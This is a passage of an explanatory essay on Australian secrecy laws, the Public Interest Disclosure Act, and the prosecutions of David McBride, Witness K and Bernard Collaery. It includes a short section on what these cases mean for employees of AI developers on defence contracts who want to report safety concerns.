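# Prosecuting national-security leakers: the McBride and Collaery cases and whistleblowing inside AI developers

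## How secrecy offences and whistleblower protections meet

In recent years Australia has prosecuted several people over disclosures of government secrets. David McBride, an army lawyer, gave journalists classified documents about the war in Afghanistan. A former intelligence officer known only as Witness K and his lawyer, Bernard Collaery, faced charges over the disclosure of an Australian spying operation against Timor-Leste. To their supporters, all three are whistleblowers, insiders who report what they believe is wrongdoing or danger to someone they think can act on it. Prosecutors relied largely on secrecy offences, which make it a crime to disclose, or sometimes merely to take or keep, protected government information without authority. The same act can be both whistleblowing and a secrecy offence, and fairly technical rules determine which counts in court. Officials, contractors and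 journalists who watch such a case may also draw conclusions from the outcome about what happens to people who disclose secrets.

### What makes information classified

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if released. Only people who have a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning they need the information for their official duties, may see it. Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Guide to Assessing and Protecting Official Information* (2025), a document is PROTECTED if its release could do moderate damage, such as a major loss of confidence in the government or a life-threatening injury. It is SECRET if the damage could be serious, such as the exposure of current military movements or the death of one person or a small group. It is TOP SECRET if the damage could be exceptionally grave, such as widespread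 loss of life or the collapse of political stability in Australia.

The person who creates a document chooses its marking, because the author is thought to be best placed to judge how sensitive it is. Marking too low risks a security breach, while marking too high has few consequences for the author, though the guide warns that a military operation could fail if someone urgently needs over-classified information. In 2024, media and civil-liberties groups raised possible over-classification with the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), the official who reviews Australia's security laws. The INSLM's *Secrecy Review* records their concern but does not test it. The damage scale itself presents a more awkward problem. If a major loss of confidence in the government counts as damage, then evidence of serious official misconduct can qualify for a classification because of the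 misconduct it reveals.

### What a secrecy offence punishes

In the INSLM's *Secrecy offences* (2024), a speech to a conference on transparency, the monitor Jake Blight put the number of secrecy offences and non-disclosure duties in Australian federal law at 875 or more. The Parliamentary Library's *Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing on a reform bill, divides them into three groups. The largest, with 569 provisions, protects particular kinds of information; one provision forbids an investigator of a space-launch accident to disclose a safety report. Another 295 impose a duty of silence on officials, and section 122.4 of the Criminal Code makes breaching any such duty a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The remaining 11 are general offences, which date from 2018 and are in Part 5.6 of the Criminal Code, and some of them carry up to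 ten years.

Under the general secrecy offences, as Blight described them, it is a crime to disclose a document that an official has marked "secret" or "top secret", and prosecutors need not show that the disclosure did any harm or was likely to. Much the same applies to disclosing almost anything to do with an intelligence agency. Blight argued that a court should have to find a real risk of harm to security, defence or a similar interest. He also pointed out that some of the policies under which officials classify documents are themselves classified, so an outsider may be unable to read the rule on which the crime depends.

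People outside government can commit an offence without disclosing anything, because the law also punishes them for "dealing with" certain information, which includes receiving, possessing, copying or hiding it. Blight gives the example of a defence reporter who opens an unsolicited envelope, finds a document stamped "secret" and takes it straight to the newspaper's lawyer. The reporter has probably committed an offence by receiving and keeping the document. The lawyer may have committed others by reading it, making a file note and telling the reporter to lock it in the safe. Defences might apply, and the police might sensibly decide not to pursue the matter, but Blight thought neither possibility was a good enough answer and recommended that Parliament repeal this offence.

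Prosecutions are rare. The Parliamentary Library cites a government count in which prosecutors used only 18 secrecy provisions between 1985 and late 2023, mostly in tax, social security and law enforcement. According to the INSLM, nobody had been prosecuted under the 2018 offences by October 2024. The well-known cases mostly concerned earlier disclosures, so they came under older laws. Any deterrent effect the 2018 offences had in those years therefore came from their existence, and perhaps from trials under other statutes.

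### When the law protects a disclosure

A disclosure is protected if a statute shields the person who makes it from punishment. Protection depends on what is disclosed, who receives it and what steps the person took first. For federal officials in Australia, the main statute is the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 (PID Act). A person whose disclosure meets the Act's terms is immune from criminal, civil and disciplinary liability for making it, and anyone who takes revenge on them commits an offence. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *How the public interest disclosure scheme works* (2026), a guide for government agencies, explains those terms.

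"Official" also covers members of the Defence Force and employees of companies, including subcontractors, that provide goods or services under a federal contract. The report must concern a listed kind of wrongdoing, such as illegal conduct, corruption, deception in scientific research or an unreasonable danger to health and safety. Disagreement with government policy does not qualify, nor does an intelligence agency's proper performance of its functions. An official needs only a reasonable belief, not proof. But the immunity may not cover what the official does to gather proof, so someone who copies files to support a lawful report could still be liable for the copying.

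The whistleblower must then choose whom to tell. Disclosures fall into three levels, which an invented case can illustrate. An engineer at a defence contractor discovers that colleagues have falsified a safety test.

- Internal disclosure stays within the organisation: she tells her supervisor.
- External disclosure goes to an outside authority: she takes the matter to the Ombudsman.
- Public disclosure goes to the press or the public at large: she sends the test results to a newspaper.

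The PID Act's terms cause some confusion. A report to the Ombudsman is "internal" because it stays within government, while going to a journalist counts as "external disclosure".

For protection under the Act, the engineer would do better to report to an authorised officer of the agency that holds the contract than to a supervisor in her own firm. She can go directly to the Ombudsman if she reasonably believes that the Ombudsman ought to investigate. Protection for going to a newspaper is much harder to get. She must already have reported within government, and either the investigation must have run past its time limit (normally 90 days) or she must reasonably believe that the investigation, or the response to it, was inadequate. She may reveal no more than is reasonably necessary to identify the wrongdoing, and the disclosure must not, on balance, be contrary to the public interest, a test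 that weighs the seriousness of the wrongdoing against, among other things, any risk to security or defence. If the agency declines to investigate, she can complain to the Ombudsman, but she does not gain the right to go to the press. A separate emergency route covers substantial and imminent dangers to health, safety or the environment, but an official who has not first reported internally can use it only in exceptional circumstances.

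Neither of the PID Act's routes to the press is open for intelligence information, which includes anything that originated with an intelligence agency and some material from the Department of Defence. The Act protects disclosures of such information only within government. *Whistleblowing to the Media* (Ananian-Welsh, 2020), a law-reform briefing, singled out the intelligence sector for significant gaps in protection. An official may consult a lawyer about a disclosure, but only without revealing intelligence information, and the lawyer must hold a suitable clearance if the official knows, or ought to know, that the material is classified.

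An official who misses one of these conditions loses the Act's immunity for that disclosure, and the secrecy offences then apply in full, even if the wrongdoing is real and the official's motive is good. Going to a reporter on day 60 instead of day 91, for example, can turn a protected disclosure into a crime.

### How a prosecution could change what other people do

Governments want secrecy offences to deter leaks. The INSLM's *Secrecy Offences*, the official summary of the monitor's 2024 report, accepts that this deterrence is proper where a disclosure could genuinely harm national interests. But a prosecution could also have a chilling effect, in which fear of punishment discourages lawful or valuable disclosures, including by people who are never charged.

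Fear of the sentence is the simplest way a prosecution can deter disclosure. McBride received five years and eight months in prison in 2024. Richard Boyle, a tax official who gave journalists information about aggressive debt collection, received a 12-month good behaviour bond the following year. Someone considering a disclosure will probably remember the prison term better than the bond, though this is a guess.

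A prosecution can also punish a defendant who is never sentenced. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The unjust prosecution of Bernard Collaery* reports more than 50 preliminary hearings, many in closed court, and over a dozen judgments before the Attorney-General dropped the case in July 2022. The Centre campaigned against the prosecution, but the judgments it lists are a matter of record. Academics who met the INSLM in 2024 suggested that the cost of a defence could by itself make people and organisations more cautious, a concern that an acquittal does not remove.

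Doubt about the protections is a third deterrent, and it can affect even people who have followed every rule. The Human Rights Law Centre reported that in 2022 both Boyle and McBride were relying on federal whistleblowing law for their defence. Both later pleaded guilty. Such cases could easily persuade an onlooker that the PID Act does not work, though they may make it look less effective than it is. An official whom the Act protects successfully is unlikely to appear in a criminal court, so its successes are far less visible than its failures. Journalists have a similar difficulty with their own defence under the 2018 offences. There had been no prosecutions, so the defence was untested, and participants told the INSLM that many journalists might not feel able to rely on it.

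Fear can also spread to the people whose help a whistleblower needs. Collaery was Witness K's lawyer, and his prosecution may make other lawyers wary of taking on similar clients. One participant in the INSLM's meetings described a junior lawyer at a civil-society group who receives worrying material and forwards it to a supervisor for advice, which may be an offence. Some of the academics had seen evidence of a chilling effect among journalists and media organisations, but less among academics. These are the impressions of people who mostly wanted the law narrowed. They make a chilling effect plausible but don't show how large it is.

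Prosecutions may also make later disclosures safer, because a trial attracts attention that can lead to reform. Federal police adopted new policies for sensitive investigations after the case of Annika Smethurst, a journalist whose home they had searched. Some of the people who met the INSLM thought the policies offered little real protection because the police could change them at any time. A link between the McBride and Collaery cases and legislation is harder to establish. Campaigners used both cases to argue for change, but the Parliamentary Library traces the 2026 bill, which set out to repeal or decriminalise more than 300 secrecy provisions, to a series of official reviews that began in 2008, long before either prosecution.

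The other possibility is that an official who would have called a journalist goes to an authorised officer instead. The PID Act is meant to bring this about. The Commonwealth Ombudsman writes that the limits on protection "should encourage" officials to report to the people and agencies with the responsibility to act. The public may lose little if those people investigate the report properly, but if they bury it, the disclosure is not much better than silence.

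### Why the effect is hard to measure

If fewer officials go to the press after a prosecution, the others may be reporting wrongdoing internally instead, or they may be staying silent. Someone counting newspaper stories could not tell which. In an invented example, 30 officials report serious wrongdoing internally in an ordinary year and five go to the press. After a prosecution, only one goes to the press. If internal reports rise to 34, the other four may have reported internally, but if internal reports stay at 30, those four may have said nothing.

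Counting the internal reports as well is of limited help. Their number also depends on staff training, the legal definition of a disclosure and the amount of wrongdoing, and a change in any of these could easily outweigh a difference of four. Public disclosures are harder to count. Many sources are anonymous, and the PID Act does not require journalists or other recipients to pass a disclosure on to the agency concerned, so no agency can keep a complete tally. Nobody records the disclosures that people considered and abandoned. Researchers can ask about these in surveys, but what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did.

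### Why the question reaches AI developers

AI developers (companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) now hold defence contracts. An employee on classified work who discovers that a model behaves dangerously, or that a safeguard or test does not work as claimed, may be unable to disclose this publicly without breaking the law. *Who Watches the Warfighters?* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a Harvard talk on AI in the US Department of Defense, described the mechanisms for catching such failures and protecting those who report them as struggling to keep pace. Ordinary whistleblower law may not help much even where nothing is classified. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research organisation LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), gives the example of a tester who finds that a model can help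 someone build a biological weapon, but whose company releases it anyway. California's general whistleblower statute would not protect the tester's report to the government unless the company had broken some law. The PID Act could cover an AI developer's staff who work on an Australian government contract, but it does not cover an engineer in California on a Pentagon project. The Australian prosecutions have no legal force for that engineer, though they may serve as a warning; no known study has measured whether they do.

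## The court record of the McBride case

The fullest account of what David McBride did is *R v McBride (No 4)* (2024), the judgment in which Justice David Mossop of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) Supreme Court sentenced him. Mossop worked mostly from a statement of facts agreed by the prosecution and defence, so the events are largely undisputed, though people still argue about what McBride was trying to do.

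### An army lawyer with a complaint

McBride joined the army reserve as a legal officer in 2005 and became a full-time major in 2009. On joining, he signed two acknowledgements of his duty of secrecy, both naming laws that prosecutors later used against him. He served in Afghanistan twice. From April 2011 to February 2012 he was senior legal adviser to the American commander of a force of about 5,000. His job covered the rules of engagement (the directives on when soldiers may use force) and charging or defending soldiers. From August to December 2013 he was legal officer to Australia's special forces there.

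The complaint grew mainly out of McBride's second tour. Military police were investigating killings of civilians and detainees by special forces soldiers, and McBride thought that in several cases they had no reasonable ground to suspect a crime. He also clashed with the investigators over their search warrants. Back in Australia, he told his supervisor that he would complain to the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, an internal military watchdog, and she thought this was the right way to raise it. A more senior officer asked him forcefully what he was trying to achieve, but did not tell him to stop.

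In May 2014 McBride sent the Inspector-General two one-page submissions and, a day later, reported the matter to the Australian Federal Police. Two police officers met him, told him he had not described a crime, and referred him back to the Inspector-General. In August he delivered a full submission with 86 supporting documents, most marked SECRET.

The submission dealt with five incidents. In one, Australian forces killed civilians after mistaking them for two insurgents with farm animals. In another, a bullet went through an armed man and killed a child asleep behind him. In a third, dead insurgents' hands were cut off to identify a bomb-maker. The other two were shootings of suspected insurgents. Each man had been briefly alone in a room with one soldier, who said the man had attacked him. McBride argued that none of this justified a criminal investigation, and that the military police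 were acting for the sake of appearances.

The Inspector-General appointed a former judge and a navy captain to investigate. In August 2015 they reported that they could not substantiate many of the complaints, but found some of the military police's warrants invalid because the warrants named the wrong offence. McBride read their report late that year and raised no concerns with the Inspector-General's office.

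### The documents and the journalists

Between May 2014 and December 2015, McBride printed 235 documents and took them home, at first in his backpack after work. Of these, 207 were marked SECRET. He later kept them in four plastic tubs in a lounge-room cupboard, and they were still there in February 2018 when he put the house up for sale and prospective buyers walked through it. Police seized the documents that month.

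McBride had approached two journalists before the Inspector-General's inquiry ended. In late 2014 or early 2015 he met Chris Masters, who had written about the military, at a Canberra hotel and gave him the submission and its supporting documents in a plastic bag. He then gave the same material to Andrew Clark. When Clark asked whether he was ready to go to jail, McBride replied that he obviously did not want to, but Clark could name him if necessary. Neither journalist published anything, and Clark told McBride in 2015 that he had destroyed his copies.

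In April 2016, some months after reading the inquiry's report, McBride set up a public website called The Ops Room and posted his complaints there with several internal documents. The military suspended his security clearance. Daniel Oakes, a reporter at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster, also noticed the site. McBride met Oakes in May and gave him two folders, which held more than he had given Masters or Clark.

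Oakes read the documents differently. McBride told police that Oakes called before publication to warn him that the article would accuse the special forces of killing people unnecessarily, the opposite of what McBride had been telling Oakes. McBride told Oakes never to call him again. On 10 and 11 July 2017 the ABC published the series, "The Afghan Files", which alleged war crimes by Australian special forces. On the second day the heads of the Defence Force and the Department of Defence asked the police to investigate the leak.

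McBride moved to Spain that September. Police arrested him at Sydney airport a year later, as he was leaving after a family visit.

In June 2019 federal police searched the ABC under a warrant. They found seven spreadsheets listing documents and compared the lists with what they had taken from McBride's cupboard. Excluding supporting documents, 139 items matched, and 120 of them were classified SECRET. When the ABC and the police went to court over the search, both sides accepted that the reporters had relied on "informants", in the plural, and had promised them anonymity. The police never identified a source other than McBride. Prosecutors concluded that they had a reasonable prospect of convicting Oakes too, but that prosecuting him would not be in the public interest.

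### The charges

By March 2019 McBride faced five charges under three statutes.

- Theft, under section 131.1(1) of the Criminal Code, which carries up to ten years in prison.
- Three counts of communicating military information outside his official duty, under section 73A(1) of the Defence Act 1903.
- Disclosure by a Commonwealth officer, under section 70(1) of the Crimes Act 1914, for the website. The maximum is two years.

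The Defence Act offence carries a very unusual penalty of a fine of any amount or imprisonment for any term. Parliament introduced this penalty in 1941. McBride's lawyers argued that nobody had intended it to allow very long sentences, but Mossop pointed out that Parliament had kept the penalty when rewriting the section in 2001. The prosecution's list of comparable cases contained no earlier prosecution under section 73A.

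McBride told the police that he took the documents and passed them on, and in 2019, when he had no lawyer, he formally admitted almost every fact the prosecution alleged. That left few facts to dispute, so his defence had to rest on legal arguments that either whistleblower law protected him or the disclosures were part of his duty.

### The whistleblower claim that no court decided

In February 2020 McBride claimed immunity under the PID Act. The pandemic and two postponements, one requested by prosecutors and one by McBride, delayed the hearing from 2020 to October 2022. He withdrew the claim on the day of the hearing.

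The Human Rights Law Centre's *McBride prosecution proceeding to trial after government intervention undermines whistleblowing defence* (2022) gives his side's reason. The government had just claimed public interest immunity over parts of his evidence. Under this rule, a court can keep material out of a case if releasing it would do too much harm to the public interest, here national security. The Centre first said the Attorney-General had made the claim, then corrected this to another representative of the Commonwealth. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *McBride Back On*, an article by a critic of the prosecution, adds that about 80 per cent of the hearing would have been closed to the public and that his only two witnesses faced challenges.

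No judge ever decided whether the PID Act protected McBride. The government's intervention, which his supporters often treat as the whole explanation, may well have been why he gave up his claim when he did, but the claim also had a weakness. In August 2014 the Inspector-General could not yet receive reports about military misconduct under the Act. An officer explained to McBride how he could have his submission handled as a PID Act disclosure, and he declined, saying he preferred the Inspector-General to investigate. Protection for going to the press normally depends on an earlier report within government that meets the Act's terms, and a court could easily have found that McBride never made one.

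### Two rulings in one week

The trial opened on 13 November 2023 with legal argument. To convict McBride under section 73A, the prosecution had to prove that he gave the journalists documents outside the course of his "official duty". His barrister, Stephen Odgers, wanted to argue that a soldier's duty comes from the oath to serve the sovereign, and that this service can include acting in the public interest, even against orders. Giannini's *War crime whistleblower loses appeal, flags guilty plea* reported that Odgers thought the jury should decide what the public interest required.

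The prosecutor, Patricia McDonald, replied that soldiers do not promise to do whatever they personally think is in the public interest. She said Parliament could have put those words in the oath if it had wanted them there (McKnight, 2023, *Whistleblower David McBride denied leave to appeal court decisions, trial to proceed*).

Mossop ruled for the prosecution on the Wednesday. "I have not accepted that such a duty exists," he said, as quoted in AAP's *No public interest defence for war crime whistleblower*. He planned to tell the jury that nothing in McBride's role allowed him to act in the public interest against a lawful order. The ruling removed McBride's defence to the Defence Act charges, and he had already admitted handing over the documents.

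His lawyers sought permission to appeal, and Chief Justice Lucy McCallum refused it the next day. She called the argument ambitious and the ruling "not obviously wrong". Neither side's lawyers had been able to find any authority on what "duty" meant here.

The other ruling, on the Friday, was about evidence. McBride wanted the jury to see redacted versions of classified documents, but the government again claimed public interest immunity, and Mossop upheld the claim. His reasons, which the court published in December, showed that some of the material concerned the hunt for a former Afghan soldier accused of murdering three Australians, according to McKnight (2023), in *Hunt for alleged soldier killer and a 'dead insurgent’s hands'*.

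Without the documents, McBride could not easily show a jury what he thought he was exposing. The loss probably mattered most on the theft charge, because theft requires dishonesty. Jurors who had read the documents might have been more willing to believe he had an honest reason for taking them.

McBride pleaded guilty that day. His lawyers called the two rulings together a "fatal blow", according to The Canberra Times' *Supreme Court reveals details of David McBride leaked documents*. Mossop later accepted that the ruling on the jury directions, which concerned the oath, had been decisive in changing McBride's plea.

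The Human Rights Law Centre's *McBride’s guilty plea to have a chilling effect on whistleblowing* (2023) includes comments from several critics, among them A J Brown, a professor at Griffith University who is also with Transparency International Australia. Brown accused federal agencies of "dirty tricks" to escape the whistleblower protections, and thought the protections meant little if people charged with leaking could never get a fair hearing on the public interest. The court had found that releasing the documents could endanger national security and defence. Brown's objection has some force even if that finding was correct, because the defendant still loses the evidence.

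### The sentence

McBride admitted the theft and two counts under section 73A, one for Masters and Clark and one for Oakes. He also admitted the website offence, which the judge took into account without sentencing him separately. On 14 May 2024 Mossop imposed 34 months for each of the two Defence Act counts and 27 months for the theft. The terms partly overlapped, so the later two added 17 months each, making a total of 68 months, or five years and eight months. McBride had to serve 27 months before he could get parole. These figures include a 10 per cent reduction for his late guilty plea.

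Mossop accepted that McBride had not acted for money or to help an enemy, and that he wanted to remedy what he saw as an injustice. But the judge would not call this motive honourable, and thought McBride had become obsessed with the correctness of his own opinions. McBride's lawyers also said that he had honestly believed he was committing no crime. Mossop bluntly rejected this. He thought a lawyer of McBride's ability could not really have reached that conclusion, and had only hoped to be vindicated in the end. Mossop accepted that depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and substance abuse had contributed to the offending, but only in a minor way.

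Most of the evidence about harm concerned the risk of it. Both sides agreed that publishing the information in many of the documents would have damaged, or would have been likely to damage, Australia's defence, security or foreign relations. The rules of engagement were still sensitive years later, because an enemy who knew the limits on Australian troops could exploit them. Australia had to warn its foreign partners that outsiders might have seen their information, and in later operations the military took precautions that the judgment does not describe. There was no evidence that anyone but the journalists had read the documents, and nobody in the military had investigated whether anyone had. The website posed very little risk. Mossop declined the defence's request to find that the harm or risk of harm was low overall, and described the harm to the community as significant.

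Mossop gave great weight to general deterrence, which means punishing one person to discourage others. He wrote that "self-confident people with strong opinions" must know that they will face significant punishment if they break their duty of secrecy to advance those opinions. He added, in a qualification that news reports tend to leave out, that deterrence may matter less where a disclosure is recognised as in the public interest, or where the person had no legitimate way to raise the problem. McBride's lawyers had not tried to prove either.

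The prosecution gave the court a list of earlier cases, and the sentences in those that involved secret documents were much lighter.

| Case | What the defendant did | Maximum penalty | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lappas (2003) | An intelligence analyst gave a sex worker a TOP SECRET report to sell to a foreign power | Seven years for the main charge | 27 months, with release after six |
| Kessing (2007) | A former customs officer gave journalists two documents about crime and security breaches at Sydney Airport | Two years | Nine months, suspended |
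| O'Ryan (2009) | Sent four news organisations documents that could have prejudiced the work of ASIO, the domestic security service | Two years | 12 months: six in periodic detention, the rest suspended |
| Scerba (2015) | Posted two pages of a defence intelligence report on the website 4chan | Two years | 12 months, with release after three |
| McBride (2024) | Took 235 documents and gave many of them to three journalists | Ten years for theft, no limit for disclosure | 68 months, with parole possible after 27 |

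Much of the gap comes from the maximum penalties, as Mossop said, and no other case involved nearly as much SECRET material. Lappas was also seriously mentally ill. Even so, an official comparing the rows will see that trying to sell secrets to foreign governments led to an earlier release date than giving them to the press.

### The appeals

The ACT Court of Appeal dismissed McBride's appeal against his conviction and sentence on 28 May 2025. McBride had argued again that his oath gave him a duty to act in the public interest. The three judges held that the oath bound him to carry out his duties according to the law, as Arab News' *Australia whistleblower who exposed war crime allegations loses bid* reported. They also rejected his arguments that the sentencing judge had misjudged his motive, his mental health and the harm he had done.

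McBride then asked the High Court, Australia's highest court, to hear the case. In *McBride v The King* (2025), seven judges refused on 9 October 2025, explaining in one sentence that they saw "insufficient reason to doubt the correctness" of the Court of Appeal's decision. That decision therefore stands, though the High Court has never examined at length what a soldier's duty includes. McBride's minimum term ran until 13 August 2026, when he became eligible for parole.

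### The case for punishment and the critics' reply

At the sentencing hearing, the prosecution asked for full-time imprisonment, while the defence asked that McBride serve any custodial sentence in the community under supervision. Consortium News' *Judges Weighing Appeal By Whistleblower Who Exposed Cover-Up of Australian War Crimes* (2025), which is sympathetic to McBride, reports that McDonald restated the principle behind the prosecution at the appeal hearing. She said that his main duty was to follow orders and that his appointment as a legal officer did not include informing the press. She also argued that secrecy itself serves the public interest. This argument is stronger than critics tend to allow, because a military cannot promise its allies or its own soldiers that it will protect what they tell it if each officer decides which secrets to keep.

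McBride's lawyer, Eddie Lloyd, answered that it cannot be illegal to tell the truth, and that a soldier who reports wrongdoing out of conscience deserves protection. Other critics invoked the Nuremberg trials of 1945–46, which established that following orders does not excuse a war crime. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *McBride Heads to the High Court, After His Draconian Sentence Stands* (2025), McBride hoped to put this argument to the High Court. The comparison is weak because the Nuremberg principle applies to soldiers who commit crimes under orders. McBride was ordered to keep documents confidential, and he could have obeyed without harming anyone in Afghanistan.

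The critics' claim about the order of events is better supported. McBride went to prison in May 2024, before any Australian soldier had been convicted of a war crime committed in Afghanistan.

### What McBride meant to expose

In reasons quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *Australian whistleblower David McBride’s appeal rejected*, the Court of Appeal wrote that McBride's concern was that the military was over-investigating allegations of war crimes. His supporters say almost the opposite, describing him as the man who revealed Australian war crimes.

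The papers from 2014 support the judges' view. McBride told the police that the investigations wasted money and hurt the soldiers under suspicion. His submission to the Inspector-General defended the soldiers in all five incidents, including the two who had shot detainees. His reaction to Oakes's article is hard to explain if he had wanted that story told. Some of his sympathisers give a similar account. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers, McBride objected to the scapegoating of ordinary soldiers, and Oakes found the evidence of war crimes in his documents.

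McBride calls the judges' version deceptive. He says he was complaining about both the pursuit of minor incidents from 2013 onwards and the covering-up of major crimes in 2012. His police interviews give this some support. He said in 2018 that the searches and investigations had never been his real point, that the leadership habitually lied to the public, and that "it matters when generals lie". But by then he was on bail and facing a theft charge, and the ABC's stories had been public for more than a year. Mossop's long summary of the 2014 submission mentions no hidden murders from 2012. Most likely, McBride thought his commanders were dishonest and cared more about appearances than about their soldiers, and he took the investigations as proof. Oakes thought the same folders contained evidence that some of those soldiers had committed murder.

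McBride's purpose affected his sentence. Mossop agreed that the subject of "The Afghan Files" was of significant public interest, but he gave McBride no credit for it, partly because the articles were the reverse of what McBride had intended. The articles' value to the public depends on whether they were accurate.

### The Brereton inquiry

Mossop's other reason for giving no credit was that the military had already begun to investigate. Major General Paul Brereton was leading an inquiry for the Inspector-General that had started more than a year before the Defence Force learned of McBride's disclosures. To identify issues to examine, Brereton used parts of McBride's internal report, which was lawful and which McBride had been allowed time at work to write. Brereton used nothing from the leaks. In August 2016 he emailed McBride and invited him to talk. McBride did not answer and does not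 remember receiving the email.

Brereton's public report appeared in November 2020. It found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents, none of them in the heat of battle, and that 25 current or former personnel were involved. It recommended that police investigate 19 people. The government set up a separate Office of the Special Investigator to build criminal cases. Police laid the first murder charge in March 2023, against Oliver Schulz, a former special forces soldier, over the shooting of an Afghan man in 2012. When McBride lost his appeal in May 2025, no court had yet convicted an Australian soldier of a war crime in Afghanistan.

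On this record, McBride's internal complaint helped the official inquiry more than his leak did, even though he argued in it for fewer investigations. The leak brought publicity, but the judgments don't show how far that helped to get Brereton's findings published or the Special Investigator appointed.

### What one case can show about deterrence

Members of the military now have a much clearer idea of what could happen to them if they leak. Before McBride, section 73A was an open-ended threat with no known prosecutions. McBride has now been sentenced under it, and the courts have rejected the argument that the oath permits disclosure in the public interest. Just over seven years passed between his arrest and the High Court's refusal. Mossop thought that being prosecuted would help deter McBride from offending again.

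The court record contains no evidence on whether the case has kept anyone else quiet. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Whistleblower's Lengthy Sentence Will Deter Others from Exposing Crime and Corruption* is a title that makes a prediction, and it comes from an opponent of the prosecution. Mossop's remarks about deterrence express a hope that punishment will work. The record does show how McBride responded to the threat of prison. He had signed the secrecy acknowledgements, completed security training five times and talked about jail with a journalist, and he still went ahead. But courts only hear cases against people whom the threat failed to stop, so the record would not include another officer in the same headquarters who thought about copying documents and decided against it.

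The case's effect on other potential whistleblowers probably depends on how much they know about it. Anyone who reads the judgment will learn that McBride took documents in bulk, stored them carelessly, went to journalists while an inquiry was still open and turned down the chance to use the PID Act. A more careful whistleblower could reasonably expect to be in a better position. Most people will have seen only the far more frightening headlines, in which the ABC reported war crimes and its source went to prison.

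The two rulings of November 2023 also differ in scope. The ruling on the oath concerns soldiers, and a civilian engineer at a defence contractor has sworn no such oath. Public interest immunity can also affect civilians. Whenever the evidence of wrongdoing is classified, the government can ask a court to withhold it, so a contractor's employee who relied on the PID Act could meet the same obstacle that McBride met in October 2022. Because McBride withdrew his claim, there is no judgment showing how a court would deal with that obstacle.

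## The court record of the Witness K and Collaery cases

The prosecutions of Witness K and Bernard Collaery left a much thinner public record than McBride's. Witness K pleaded guilty and the government dropped the case against Collaery, so neither case went to trial. Most of the published rulings concern how much of Collaery's trial would have been open to the public. For events before 2013, the main source is Collaery, who had an obvious interest in how those events were portrayed.

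### The alleged operation and Witness K's complaint

In 2004 Australia was negotiating with Timor-Leste, its small and very poor neighbour, over oil and gas under the sea between them. Witness K was an officer of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS), the country's foreign spy agency. According to The New Daily (2021), he reportedly installed listening devices in Timor-Leste's cabinet room, allegedly on the instructions of the agency's head, David Irvine. Collaery later told the ABC that a technical team had gone to Dili, the capital, to liaise with an Australian aid crew that was renovating the rooms. He said there were bugs in a hollow wall and a "listening post" that produced a transcript. In 2006 the two countries signed a treaty that split revenue from the Greater Sunrise gas area equally.

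The Australian government has never confirmed the operation. Its policy is to neither confirm nor deny reports about intelligence matters, which explains much of what later happened in court.

At some point before April 2010, Witness K complained to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS), who oversees the spy agencies. Collaery (2015), in *National security, legal professional privilege, and the Bar Rules*, a speech at the Australian National University, said the complaint was about a promotion. This differs from the common description of Witness K as an insider who first took the bugging to the IGIS. According to the speech, ASIS had not confirmed him in a senior job that he had long been doing, and had told him there was a need for "generational change". He took this to mean that the agency was using its technical operations in ways he thought immoral. The Inspector-General,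 Ian Carnell, wrote back with several options, including private legal action. Collaery, a Canberra lawyer and former Attorney-General of the ACT, then took Witness K on as a client.

Carnell's successor, Thom, responded to press reports about the affair in December 2013. Thom's *2013 IGIS Public Statement* (2013) reported that a search of the office's files back to 2004 had found no record of an ASIS officer raising concerns about Australian activity in East Timor. Carnell did not recall any such concerns either. Both accounts can be true if Witness K complained about his career and left out the bugging, and he may have had little choice but to leave it out. Collaery pointed out that the office had conceded to a parliamentary committee that it was unclear whether Witness K could have told it about the operation. In 2014, the office declined to tell a senator whether Witness K had been in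 contact with it (IGIS, *Answers to Questions on Notice*, 2014).

Collaery said he and his colleagues spent two years working out whether the operation was lawful. ASIS may act only in the interests of Australia's national security, foreign relations or "national economic well-being". He considered an agreement made in Canberra to bug a friendly government for commercial advantage to be a conspiracy to defraud under ACT law. Intelligence officers have immunity for the "proper performance" of their agency's functions, but Collaery thought this operation fell outside those functions. He also argued it needed a written direction from a minister, and Witness K never saw one.

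The argument is weakest on the phrase "national economic well-being", because a larger share of a gas field could well come under it. No court has decided whether it does. Collaery tried to subpoena documents about whether anyone had lawfully authorised the operation, but Justice David Mossop, who later sentenced McBride, refused him in 2022.

### The arbitration, the searches and the wait for charges

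On 23 April 2013 Timor-Leste began an arbitration against Australia, with Collaery as one of its legal advisers. Timor-Leste argued that the 2006 treaty was invalid because Australia had spied on it and so had not negotiated in good faith. Ten days later two Australian ministers issued a press release that described the allegation, said it was not new, declined to confirm or deny it, and insisted that Australia had acted in good faith.

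On 3 December 2013, just before the arbitrators were due to meet in The Hague, officers of ASIO, the domestic security service, searched Collaery's home and office in Canberra. Collaery was already in the Netherlands. By his account, 15 or more officers came and went all day, took the phone of the only employee present and refused to give her a copy of the warrant. Byrne (2021), in *Former Australian spy Witness K spared jail time over conspiracy charges*, reported a raid on Witness K's home as well. Australia cancelled Witness K's passport, so he could not travel to The Hague to give evidence. Irvine, who had run ASIS in 2004, now ran ASIO, and Collaery said that Irvine had requested the warrant. Timor-Leste's prime minister, Xanana Gusmão, called the raid "unconscionable and unacceptable conduct" (Gusmão (2013), in *Statement by the Prime Minister of Timor-Leste*).

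Timor-Leste challenged the seizure of the documents at the International Court of Justice. Australia argued that the usual protection for lawyers' papers did not apply, because there was reason to suspect that Collaery had obtained the material through national security offences. In 2014 the court ordered Australia not to interfere with communications between Timor-Leste and its legal advisers about the dispute. Australia returned the documents.

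Collaery gave the ABC two interviews on the day of the searches and another the next day. All three later became the basis of criminal charges.

Prosecutors charged both men in June 2018 (Law Council of Australia, 2018), four and a half years after the searches. Police had confirmed in 2014 that they were investigating after a referral from ASIO, according to *Timor-Leste spy case* (Safi, 2014). The federal prosecuting office, CDPP (2023), attributed the delay partly to the need to consider national security and the practicalities of prosecuting an intelligence matter. A prosecution also required the consent of the federal Attorney-General, a government minister.

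### Five charges, and why a lawyer could face them

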